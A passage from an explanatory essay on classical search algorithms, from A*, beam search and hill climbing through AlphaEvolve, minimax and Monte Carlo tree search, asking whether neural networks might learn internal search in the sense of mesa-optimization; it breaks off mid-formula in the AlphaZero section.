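Here *g*(*n*) is the cost of the cheapest path to *n* that the algorithm has found so far, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the cheapest remaining cost from *n* to a goal. The algorithm keeps a list of open states, those it has reached but not yet developed:

1. Put the initial state on the list.
2. Select the open state with the lowest *f*.
3. If it is a goal, stop and return the path to it.
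4. Otherwise, generate its successors, calculate *f* for each, add them to the list and go back to step 2. If this reveals a cheaper path to a state found earlier, use the cheaper path from then on.

Suppose a driver can reach a destination through either of two towns, North and South. The route through North is 6 miles to the town and 8 miles from there to the destination, and the route through South is 5 miles and then 7. The algorithm doesn't yet have the lengths of the second stretches, but it has the straight-line distances to the destination: 9 miles from the start, 4 from North and 6 from South.

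| Selected | *f* = *g* + *h* | Open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 + 9 = 9 | North 10, South 11 |
| North | 6 + 4 = 10 | South 11, destination 14 |
| South | 5 + 6 = 11 | destination 12 |
| Destination | 12 + 0 = 12 | none |

After the second selection, A* has a complete route of 14 miles. It continues because South has a lower *f*, and developing South reveals the 12-mile route. A program that judged states by *h* alone would choose North, then the destination, and return the 14-mile route.

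South has a value of 11, although the best route through it is 12 miles long, because *f* adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining. This sum equals the length of an actual route only at the destination, where nothing remains to estimate. The check in step 3 is a separate yes-or-no test, like those in generate-and-test, and *f* only determines which states A* tests and in what order.

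Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* returns a lowest-cost path if *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost and every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. Until A* stops, at least one state on a lowest-cost path is on the open list with the correct *g*. If *h* is never too high, that state's *f* is no higher than the cost of the whole path, which is 12 miles in our example, so A* can't first select a goal reached by a 14-mile route. Straight-line distance never overestimates because no road is shorter than a straight line. If we raised South's estimate from 6 to 10, above the 7 miles that actually remain, South's *f* would be 15 and A* would return the 14-mile route.

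A* can solve a find-best problem without listing every route because it can ignore all the ways of completing an unfinished path whose lowest possible cost is higher than the cost of a finished one. How much it can ignore depends on *h*. Setting *h* to 0 everywhere is safe, since it never exceeds the true cost, but it gives no information about where the goal is. With higher estimates that still never exceed the true cost, A* usually develops fewer states. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved that, under an assumption about how consistent the estimates are, no algorithm that guarantees a lowest-cost path develops fewer states than A*.

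### Why people rarely search best-first

Best-first search has to store every state it might return to. Simon and Newell used this to explain how chess players studied by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot chose their moves. The players followed one line of moves until they reached a position they could judge, then went back to the position on the board and started another line. A program called MATER, which looked for checkmates, instead switched to whichever half-explored line looked most promising, and this was apparently more efficient. According to Simon and Newell, the players did not search this way because their short-term memory was too small to hold the positions they might return to.

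Simon and Newell qualified the whole theory because of the same limit. Human problem solvers work on one thing at a time, can hold only a few symbols in short-term memory, and take seconds to store anything in long-term memory. They wrote that a system without these limits, such as a parallel one, "might seek problem solutions in quite different ways". A neural network is a parallel system, so evidence about how people search is a poor guide to how a network would search.

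The Graph Traverser also had a memory limit. When its tree reached a preset size, the program restarted the search from the most promising undeveloped state and discarded the rest of the tree. Beam search, by contrast, discards candidates at every step.

### Beam search

In 1971 a group of scientists that included Newell proposed a five-year program to build a machine that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. A recognizer has to find the sentence that best matches a stretch of sound, and the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes several systems that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built, which searched in different ways. Hearsay-I, from 1972, used best-first search. Dragon, from 1974, examined every permitted path in parallel, which guaranteed the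 best match but made it about five to ten times slower than Hearsay-I.

Harpy, from 1976, combined features of both. Lowerre (1976), in *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes it as searching only a few of the best paths in parallel. At each decision point, Harpy kept the best path and a "beam" of near misses around it and permanently discarded the rest. On a task with 1,011 words, it got 3 percent of the words wrong and misunderstood 5 percent of the sentences, well within the original target of 10 percent. Reddy calls the search technique instrumental in this success. But Harpy had other advantages, including a single network into which its designers had compiled its knowledge of grammar and pronunciation in advance, so the results don't measure the effect of beam search alone.

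A common version of beam search keeps a fixed number of candidates, *k*, called the width:

1. Start with an empty sequence.
2. Extend every sequence in the beam in every permitted way.
3. Score all the extended sequences.
4. Keep the *k* best and discard the others permanently.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the sequences are complete, then return the best one.

When the candidates are sentences, the score is usually a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the words, each given the words before it:

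*P*(*w*₁, …, *wₙ*) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *P*(*wₙ* | *w*₁, …, *wₙ*₋₁)

Suppose a two-word sentence can begin with either A or B. A has a probability of 0.6, and its most likely continuation has a probability of 0.5. B has a probability of 0.4, but its most likely continuation has a probability of 0.9.

| First word | Its probability | Best continuation | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
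| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

With a width of 1, beam search keeps A, discards B and returns a sentence with a probability of 0.30. With a width of 2, it keeps both beginnings and returns the better sentence, with a probability of 0.36.

A wider beam doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose three beginnings of a sentence have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The third beginning leads to the most probable sentence, at 0.225. A beam of width 2 discards that beginning before extending it and returns a sentence with a probability of 0.20.

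A* would find the best sentence in both examples. We can turn probabilities into costs by taking their negative logarithms, so that multiplying probabilities becomes adding costs. In the first example, A costs 0.51 and B costs 0.92. With *h* set to 0, A* develops A first and finds a complete sentence with a cost of 1.20. B is still open at a lower cost, 0.92, so A* develops it too and finds the sentence with a cost of 1.02. Beam search with a width of 1 can't do this because it has already discarded B.

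In return, beam search keeps the amount of work predictable. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ sequences of ten words. A beam search of width 5 scores 1,000 sequences at the first step and 5,000 at each of the other nine, or 46,000 in total.

### Beam search around a network and inside one

Programmers also use beam search to generate text with language models. In one forward pass, the network takes the text so far and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A separate program, the decoder, uses these probabilities to choose each token. A beam-search decoder runs the network on each sequence in the beam and multiplies the sequence's probability by that of each possible next token. It keeps only the most probable of the extended sequences and repeats.

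This is search but not learned search, because a programmer wrote the loop, chose the width and wrote the rule that discards sequences. Training produced the network that supplies the probabilities, and that network may do nothing more than estimate the next word. If a system returns the 0.36 sentence with a width of 2 and the 0.30 sentence with a width of 1, the difference comes entirely from the decoder, since the network is the same.

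For a network to perform beam search internally, its activations during a forward pass would have to represent both A and B as possible beginnings. Later activations would have to represent continuations of each, along with something that worked as a score, and the score would have to affect which continuation survived. Assigning probabilities to both words wouldn't be enough. A network trained to predict text should give A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4 if that is how often they occur, and it can do so without working out what follows either.

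*Large Vocabulary Search Algorithms*, a chapter in a speech-recognition textbook, distinguishes the search graph that a grammar implies from the part of it that beam search constructs. The grammar implies a path for every permitted sentence, including those the search never reaches. Similarly, a language model can assign a probability to any sentence we give it, so in a sense it covers an enormous space of sentences. This doesn't show whether it constructs and compares any of them while it chooses a word.

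Of the procedures in this section, beam search seems the easiest to fit into a single forward pass. It handles several candidates at once, never returns to an earlier one and needs a fixed amount of memory, so each step could in principle occupy a few layers. A* keeps a growing list of states and may return to any of them at any time, which is awkward to do in a fixed number of layers. Beam search is therefore reasonable to look for, but this isn't evidence that any network has learned it.

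### The four questions

| | Means-ends analysis | A* | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the candidates? | One current state, and sometimes several possible operators | Unfinished and finished paths | Up to *k* sequences kept at each step, and their extensions |
| What produces them? | The chosen operator | A rule that lists the successors of a state | A rule that extends every sequence in the beam |
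| What scores them? | Often nothing; differences from the goal guide the choice of operator | *f* = *g* + *h*, separate from the successor rule | A running score, such as total probability |
| What do the scores decide? | If there are any, which operator to apply | Which path to extend next, and when to stop | Which sequences survive, and which one to return |

A* fits the generate-and-evaluate template well if unfinished paths count as candidates. The quantity added up along each path, such as miles, determines which path is best, while the heuristic *h* only guides the search. If we replace miles with tolls, A* looks for the cheapest route instead of the shortest, although it then needs a new *h* because straight-line distance isn't a lower bound on tolls. If we keep miles and improve *h*, A* looks for the same route and usually finds it sooner. A researcher who found *h* inside a network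 and called it the mesa-objective would therefore be wrong about what the network was searching for.

Beam search also fits, but its scorer is more separate in some systems than in others. A language-model decoder can use the same probabilities to propose the next words and to score the resulting sequences. A programmer could still add another score, such as a penalty for long sentences, without changing how the network proposes words.

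Means-ends analysis fits the 2019 definition worst. It has an explicit goal, which we could replace with another, but in its simplest form it never has a set of alternatives to score. It therefore probably falls outside the definition, like the equation solver. A network that had learned it might represent the goal, what was still missing and a subgoal such as "get the boat back", but contain no ranked list of options.

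## Hill climbing and evolutionary search

A* and beam search build an answer piece by piece. Other methods, such as hill climbing, start with a complete answer and improve it. Suppose a driver has ten parcels to deliver and wants a short route. In one form of hill climbing, the driver picks any order for the stops, tries swapping two of them, keeps the swap if it makes the route shorter, and repeats until no swap helps. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but each order has only 45 possible swaps.

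Andrew Barto, in *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space*, describes the method with three parts: a set of candidates, an objective function *f* that gives each candidate a score, and a neighborhood function *N* that lists the candidates one small change away. In our terms, *f* is the evaluation function and *N* is the generator. Simple hill climbing works like this:

1. Start with any candidate *x*.
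2. Go through the neighbors in *N*(*x*) one at a time and score each.
3. As soon as a neighbor scores higher than *x*, make it the new *x* and go back to step 2.
4. If no neighbor scores higher, stop and return *x*.

Steepest-ascent hill climbing scores all the neighbors before it moves, and then moves to the best one if that one beats *x*.

Take seven positions in a row, where the neighbors of a position are the ones directly to its left and right:

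| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

A climb from position 0 moves to position 1 and then to position 2, where the value is 4. The neighbors of position 2 have values of 3 and 2, so the climb stops there and never reaches the 7 at position 5. From position 3, steepest-ascent hill climbing compares the 4 on the left with the 5 on the right, moves right, and reaches the 7. Simple hill climbing, if it checks the left neighbor first, accepts the 4 and stops at position 2.

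Steepest ascent reaches the 7 from four of the seven positions. A common remedy is to climb several times from random starting points and keep the best result. One random start has a 4/7, or 57 percent, chance of reaching the 7, and two starts have a 1 − (3/7)², or 82 percent, chance of reaching it at least once.

Hill climbing needs very little memory, because it stores only the current candidate. The price is that it can't return to an earlier one, as A* can. Simulated annealing, a variant that Barto mentions, sometimes accepts a worse candidate instead. In its usual form, it accepts a drop of size *d* with probability

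*e*⁻*ᵈ*ᐟ*ᵀ*

where *T* is a number called the temperature. Moving from position 2 to position 3 is a drop of 2, so the probability is 37 percent when *T* is 2 and about 2 percent when *T* is 0.5. The program usually starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually, so that it wanders at first and climbs later.

### Why comparing candidates isn't enough

Hill climbing needs more than a way to score candidates. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Marvin Minsky pointed out that a comparator, a device that picks the better of any two candidates, "cannot alone give any improvement over exhaustive search".

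To see why, suppose the seven values were shuffled and put in closed boxes. Even with a perfect comparator, we would have to open all seven to be sure of finding the highest, since any unopened box might contain it. In the original row, we can do better by looking next to high values, because neighboring values tend to be similar. They differ by 1.8 on average, while two values picked at random differ by 2.7.

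Minsky called a structure that links similar candidates in this way a heuristic connection. It doesn't have to resemble distance in space. For the delivery driver, two routes are connected if they differ by one swap, which is useful because most of the route stays the same. Minsky deliberately kept the term informal because other writers had misused exact mathematical words such as "metric" for the same idea.

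A comparator also doesn't define a goal. It can rank 5 above 4, but it can't determine whether 5 is good enough. If its rankings are consistent, so that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, a program can still look for the best candidate it can find within a time limit. Hill climbing therefore doesn't need the test for recognizing solutions that Newell and Simon include in their definition of a problem. It stops when no neighbor is better, whether or not it has found anything useful.

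### Local peaks and mesas

The 4 at position 2 is a local peak because it is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Minsky thought that people worried too much about local peaks. He argued that on really difficult problems, finding any significant peak at all is harder. A small change to a candidate usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so most of the space is made up of flat regions, which Minsky called mesas. A program that takes small steps on a mesa wanders without gaining any information.

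Barto's example is a search for a good recipe among all possible lists of cooking instructions, scored by taste. Almost every random list produces something inedible, and so do its neighbors. Hill climbing could improve a decent recipe but is nearly useless for finding the first one.

Whether a space has mesas depends on which candidates count as neighbors. Suppose the badly made lock, whose dials click at the right digits, has the combination 472 and is set to 000, and the score is the number of correct dials. If a step turns one dial by one notch, the six neighbors are 100, 900, 010, 090, 001 and 009. They all score 0, so the climb stops at 000. If a step sets one dial to any digit, there are 27 neighbors, and three of them (400, 070 and 002) score 1. The climb then reaches 472 in three moves. The two cases have the same evaluation function and differ only in the heuristic connection.

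Bennett and Dietterich show that simple hill climbing is guaranteed to find the best candidate only if there is exactly one hill and no flat regions. Both conditions depend on how the generator relates to the scores, so hill climbing can't be derived from generate-and-test just by moving knowledge from the test into the generator.

Minsky's "mesa" is the flat-topped landform and is unrelated to the "mesa" in mesa-optimization, but his problem matters for whether training can produce a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a training method that makes small improvements can reach a learned algorithm only if performance keeps rising, at least roughly, along the way. A search procedure might bring no benefit until a large part of it is in place, in which case training might never find one, even if a complete procedure would make the network perform very well.

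Minsky described an early program search that ran into this difficulty. Richard Friedberg designed a machine to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer, with tasks such as computing the "and" of two bits. After each success, the machine became more likely to use the same instructions in the same places. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have. Friedberg attributed this partly to changing one instruction at a time, which kept the machine on a mesa. After several modifications, it was only slightly worse than chance. Friedberg and his colleagues found this encouraging, but Minsky thought the modifications had merely made the steps larger and more random, which would bring any such machine closer to chance. He also thought it was a mistake to reward single instructions, because a program works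 through groups of instructions that belong together.

### Following a gradient

When candidates are lists of numbers and the score changes smoothly, a program can calculate which way to move instead of scoring the neighbors. Gradient descent does this to lower a network's error. Gradient ascent reverses the sign to raise a score. For a single number *x*, its rule is

new *x* = *x* + *η* × (slope of *f* at *x*)

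where *η* is the learning rate.

Suppose the score is *f*(*x*) = −(*x* − 3)², which is highest at *x* = 3. The slope at *x* is −2(*x* − 3). Starting from 0 with *η* = 0.25:

| *x* | Slope | Step | New *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 2.625 |

The values of *x* approach 3, but the program never compares two of them. It uses the slope at the current *x*, not the score, so adding 100 to every score wouldn't change its steps. Because basic gradient ascent doesn't check whether a step has raised the score, it can accept a move that hill climbing would reject. With *η* = 1.5, for example, the first step takes *x* from 0 to 9, and the score falls from −9 to −36.

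When a program has no formula for *f*, it can't calculate the slope, but Minsky described how to estimate it by changing each parameter slightly and measuring the effect. This requires testing candidates again, but only a few. With ten parameters, it takes 11 evaluations, one for the current setting and one for each change, while trying every combination of ten values for each parameter would take 10¹⁰. For Minsky, the method's great virtue was that the work of finding a direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Programs that train neural networks avoid even these trials, because they have a formula and use it to calculate the slopes for all the weights together.

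Hubinger and colleagues class both gradient descent and genetic algorithms as local search, which they describe as based on hill climbing. Barto likewise treats training a neural network as hill climbing among its possible weights. Other writers use "local search" more narrowly, for methods that compare neighboring candidates.

The broad classification makes sense if we count each successive weight setting as a candidate. But then a procedure can be an optimizer without ever choosing between candidates. That makes it harder to exclude the equation solver from earlier, which also produced a single sequence of candidates. The best reason to treat them differently is that gradient descent uses a graded score, defined for every possible setting, while the equation solver only checks for unwanted terms. This distinction is fairly weak, since the number of unwanted terms could also serve as a score.

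The bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* is a clearer case of climbing without internal search. It swims in a straight line, stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of certain chemicals is rising, so its uphill runs are longer and it tends to end up near a local peak. Barto notes that it can't examine a place before going there. Its candidates are places in the water, not representations inside the bacterium, so its climbing does not meet the 2019 requirement of internal search.

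### Searching with a population

Evolutionary search keeps many candidates instead of one:

1. Start with a population of candidates and score each.
2. Choose some of the better ones as parents.
3. Make new candidates by changing a parent (mutation) or combining several (recombination).
4. Score the new candidates.
5. Decide which candidates to keep, and go back to step 2.

Beam search also keeps several candidates and discards the rest, but it extends unfinished answers, while evolutionary search usually modifies complete ones.

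Recombination can make a jump that hill climbing can't. If a mutation turns one dial by one notch on the earlier lock with the combination 472, the candidates 499 and 072, which score 1 and 2, have no better neighbors. Combining the first digit of 499 with the last two digits of 072 produces 472. This works because each digit contributes to the score separately. If only the complete combination counted, we would have no reason to choose these two as parents.

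A population can also explore several hills at once, although selection may soon confine it to one. Suppose it contains positions 1 and 4 from the earlier example, with values of 3 and 5. Moving each one step to the right gives positions 2 and 5, with values of 4 and 7. If the program keeps the best two of the four, it keeps positions 5 and 4 and drops both positions on the left-hand hill. That's harmless here, but in another problem the left-hand hill might have led to a higher peak. Many evolutionary programs therefore deliberately keep some variety in the population.

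### AlphaEvolve

Programs are difficult candidates for evolutionary search, as Friedberg's machine showed. Most random changes to a program break it. Language models offer a way around this, because they can propose changes that make sense. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that works as follows:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores.
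2. The system picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with others for inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
4. A language model writes an edit, which consists of lines to find in the parent and lines to replace them with.
5. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluation function on the new program.
6. It stores the program with its scores and goes back to step 2.

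The original version used two Gemini models, a fast one for producing many proposals and a stronger one for occasional better ones. To save computation, the user can have new programs run on easy tests first, so that only promising ones go on to harder tests. The database keeps the population varied using ideas from two older techniques: saving the best program of each of several kinds, and evolving separate groups on "islands".

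AlphaEvolve's generator and evaluator are separate. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the system can't modify the evaluation function. A user with a new problem supplies a new evaluation function and starting program, and the language model can stay the same. Writing a good evaluation function can be hard, though. The experts in that study spent many months finding constraints and scores that led to valid solutions.

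One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 4³ = 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Novikov and colleagues report that nobody had improved on 49 in this setting for 56 years. The system also beat the best known results for 13 other matrix sizes. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75 percent of the time and found a better one about 20 percent of the time. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports later, more practical results, including 30 percent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. In a power-grid problem, a neural network found a workable solution in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent.

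On many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer instead of searching for one directly, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls "search mode". The evaluator scores each program by the best construction it finds in a fixed time. One search therefore produces another, as in mesa-optimization, except that we can read the inner search's code.

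For the matrix problem, the inner program had its own objective. The evaluator scored programs by how few multiplications their solutions needed and how often they found such solutions. The program that AlphaEvolve produced used gradient descent to minimize a different quantity, which included penalties for large numbers and for numbers far from an integer or half-integer. Neither penalty was part of the evaluator's score. This is a harmless example of an inner objective that differs from the outer one but helps to satisfy it. It isn't learned search, because the inner program is ordinary code and the starting program that people supplied already used gradient descent.

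### How much does the evolution contribute?

A high final score doesn't show which part of such a system produced it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 mathematical and programming tasks. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines of code that the system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical constants, but edits that changed a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

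Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and tuned only their constants, using a standard method with 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the later evolution on these tasks was therefore an inefficient way to tune constants.

In another experiment, they went back to 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs nearly always ran, and they typically scored about three quarters as high as the original. Friedberg's machine lacked a good heuristic connection, in Minsky's sense, but the language model supplies one, since the programs it writes after seeing a good program are usually decent too. This also means that much of the knowledge is in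 the generator, not in the loop around it.

The evaluation function can also fail to measure what the user wants. On the programming tasks, the systems received scores from public tests but not from the private tests used for final scoring. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. Another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

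Newer systems put more work into each proposal. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents run experiments on a program before they submit it for scoring. On two design tasks, the system produced better programs with these experiments than without them. It also matched the final quality of the older approach with far fewer evaluations, at a similar cost. The generator now does some of the testing, though the official evaluator is still separate.

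### How well each variant fits the template

| | Simple hill climbing | Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Gradient descent | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the candidates? | The current answer and one neighbor at a time | The current answer and all its neighbors | One setting at a time | A population, usually of complete answers |
| What produces them? | A rule for small changes | A rule for small changes | A step calculated from the slope | Mutation, recombination or a language model |
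| What scores them? | A separate evaluation function | A separate evaluation function | A separate objective, used only through its slope | A separate evaluation function |
| What do the scores decide? | Whether to move to this neighbor | Which neighbor to move to, and when to stop | The slope, not the score, sets the next step | Which candidates survive, become parents and are returned |

Steepest-ascent hill climbing fits the generate-and-evaluate template almost exactly, repeating it at every step. Simple hill climbing fits too, but it compares only two candidates at a time. Evolutionary search also fits well, and in AlphaEvolve, separate pieces of software generate and score the candidates. Programmers wrote the search loop, as they do for a beam-search decoder, so AlphaEvolve's success isn't evidence that the language model searches internally.

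Gradient descent has an objective that can be replaced, but it does not choose among rival candidates. It therefore does not fit the generate-and-test template, although it meets the 2019 definition as Hubinger and colleagues apply it.

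## Minimax and Monte Carlo tree search

A chess program may generate millions of positions before it makes a move. Newell and Simon remarked in their lecture that the purpose of search in chess is to evaluate solutions, not to propose them. The solution is a single move, and the rules allow only about 30 moves in a typical position. The program can list these easily, so the hard part is finding out how good each one is.

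Testing even one chess move completely would mean following every possible continuation to the end of the game. A lock presents the opposite difficulty, because there are many candidates but each is easy to test.

### Shannon's chess program

Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) explains how a computer could play chess using a partial test. It starts with two ways of playing perfectly, neither of them practical. The first is to follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. A move by White and a reply by Black allow about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 moves on each side allows about 1,000⁴⁰ = 10¹²⁰, far too many for any computer. The second is to look up the right move in a dictionary of every position, which would need about 10⁴³ entries. These methods resemble the comparer and the lookup program, the two maze solvers described earlier.

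Shannon proposed instead to look a few moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions were. The estimate *f*(*P*) for a position *P* counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts Black's total from White's. A king counts 200, so nothing can make up for losing it. Each side also loses half a point for each weak pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move. If White is a rook ahead and a bishop behind, and has four more legal moves than Black, then

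*f*(*P*) = 5 − 3 + 0.4 = 2.4

A function that judged positions perfectly would need only three values, for won, drawn and lost. Shannon's function has many values, which suits players who make mistakes. In practice, a player who is a queen ahead wins far more easily than one who is a pawn ahead.

The program can't simply head for the position with the highest score, because the opponent makes every second move. Shannon assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. The resulting method, minimax, gives each position a value *V*(*P*):

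- If *P* is at the depth limit, *V*(*P*) = *f*(*P*).
- If the program is to move, *V*(*P*) is the highest *V* among the positions one move away.
- If the opponent is to move, *V*(*P*) is the lowest *V* among the positions one move away.

In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest scores after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, respectively, so White chooses the first move. According to course slides from UMBC (2021), the mathematician Norbert Wiener also described in 1948 how a chess program could combine minimax with an evaluation function.

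*f* is a quick estimate from the position alone, while *V* is backed up from the positions below, so the two can differ for the same position. Suppose White has just captured a queen and Black can capture White's queen in return. *f* puts White 9 points ahead, but a search one move deeper finds the recapture and returns a *V* of 0. Shannon concluded that a program should apply *f* only in quiet positions and leave exchanges to the search. With *f*, the program doesn't have to search to the end of the game.

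Shannon called a program that examines every line to a fixed depth "type A". Such a program would be slow, because looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which takes more than 16 minutes at one microsecond each. It would also play weakly, because it would stop after three moves even in the middle of an exchange. By contrast, a chess master in one of de Groot's experiments examined only 16 lines and 44 positions before choosing a move.

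Shannon's "type B" program therefore has two more functions. One checks whether a position is quiet enough to score. The other, *h*(*P*, *M*), rates whether a move *M* is worth exploring, with high ratings for checks, captures and attacks. The program requires a higher rating at greater depths, so it considers every first move but only the more forceful replies. Unlike *f*, which contains knowledge about which positions are good, *h* contains knowledge about which moves to explore, so it belongs to the generator.

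### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can also save work without extra knowledge of chess. Suppose it has to choose between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of 4 and 7, and those to B lead to 2 and 9.

1. The program scores both replies to A. The opponent would choose the 4, so A is worth 4.
2. It scores the first reply to B, which is 2. The opponent can now hold B to 2 or less.
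3. A is already worth 4, so the program rejects B without scoring the second reply.

The second reply can't change the decision. If it scored 100, the opponent would choose the 2 instead, and if it scored −100, B would be even worse.

This is alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs began to use around 1958. Alpha is the highest value the program can already guarantee, and beta is the lowest value to which the opponent can already limit the program. They start at minus infinity and plus infinity. After A, alpha is 4, and after the first reply to B, beta is 2. The program stops examining replies once alpha is at least beta.

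Alpha-beta always gives the same result at the root as plain minimax. This holds whatever the estimates are, whereas the guarantee for A* depends on them. If *f* is bad, alpha-beta will return the same bad move as minimax in less time.

The program establishes that B is worth at most 2 without computing its exact value. The generate-and-evaluate template scores every candidate, but picking the best one only requires knowing that none of the others is better.

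How much the program can prune depends on the order in which it examines moves. If it started with B, it would need both replies to find that B is worth 2, and then both replies to A, so it would prune nothing. With the best possible order, *B* moves in each position and an even number of steps *D*, the number of positions it has to score at the bottom of the tree falls from *Bᴰ* to

2 × *B*ᴰᐟ² − 1

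In our example this is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. With ten moves in each position and six steps, it is 1,999 instead of 1,000,000. In the best case, alpha-beta can therefore search about twice as deep as minimax in the same time.

Strong programs come close to this. According to *Learning to Play*, the first move they try is the best one in more than 90 percent of positions. One technique for this is iterative deepening, in which the program searches one move deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that did best in the previous search. The shallow searches add little work, because the last search is usually much larger than all the earlier ones together. The scores from each search go back to the generator, where they change the order of the moves but not which moves it produces.

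### Evaluating a position by playing it out

Counting pieces gives a reasonably good estimate of who is ahead in chess, but researchers found nothing comparable for Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. A typical Go position also has around 200 possible moves, compared with about 35 in the middle of a chess game.

In 1993 the physicist Bernd Brügmann tried to do without an evaluation function. His program judged a move by playing many random games from the resulting position to the end, where the rules determine the winner, and averaging the results. Methods that rely on random samples are called Monte Carlo methods. The program played better than random, but not well.

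The example with A and B shows one weakness of averaging. If the opponent replies at random, A averages (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 and B averages (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5. The two moves look equally good, although a competent opponent would answer B with the reply worth 2. The program needs a way to concentrate on the replies that a good opponent would choose.

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, does this by building a tree and using earlier results to decide where to look next. One round has four phases:

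1. Selection. The program starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree. At each position, a rule picks the next move from the results so far.
2. Expansion. When the program reaches a position with untried moves, it adds one of the resulting positions to the tree.
3. Simulation. It plays random or nearly random moves from the new position to the end of the game. A program with a good enough evaluation function can use an estimated value instead.
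4. Backup. It goes back up the path, adds one to the visit count of every position on it, and updates their average results.

A typical search repeats this 1,000 to 10,000 times. The tree grows mostly where the results are good, whereas minimax examines all moves to the same depth.

### The UCT rule

The selection rule has to solve a dilemma. If it always picked the move with the best average, a good move that lost its first simulation might never get a second. If it spread its visits evenly, it would waste most of them on bad moves. The best-known solution is the UCT rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006. (The letters stand for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees".) It picks the move *a* with the highest value of

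*Q*(*a*) + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average result of the move so far, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the program has tried it, and *N* is the number of visits to the position where the move is made. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried moves, and the constant *c* sets the size of the bonus.

Take *c* = 1 and *N* = 10, with results between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win:

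| Move | Average *Q* | Visits *n* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |

The program tries B next, although A has the better average. If the simulation ends in a loss, B's average falls to 1.5/4 = 0.375 and its total to 1.15. A's total rises slightly to 1.19, so the program tries A next. If the simulation ends in a win, B's total is 1.40 and the program tries B again.

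On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side. Visits therefore shift toward the replies that are worst for the program, which corrects the averages in the earlier example. If 90 percent of the visits go to the opponent's better reply, A's average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7 = 4.3, and B's is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7. With still more visits, the averages approach the minimax values of 4 and 2. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the averages approach the minimax values in general, given enough simulations.

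When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, not the one with the highest average. A move that won both of its simulations has a perfect average, but two simulations are very little evidence. A move that won 600 out of 1,000 is a much safer choice. UCT keeps returning to a move only if its results stay good, so a high visit count indicates both a good average and plenty of evidence.

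Monte Carlo tree search soon brought Go programs to the level of a weak master on a small board. In chess, programs that used it were much weaker than those with alpha-beta pruning until developers combined it with neural networks.

### AlphaZero's search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. AlphaZero has a single neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability *P*(*a*) for each move *a* and a value *v*, which estimates how the game will end.

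The program uses both outputs in its tree search. The value replaces the random playout, so a simulation stops as soon as it reaches a new position. The probabilities go into the selection rule, which picks the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

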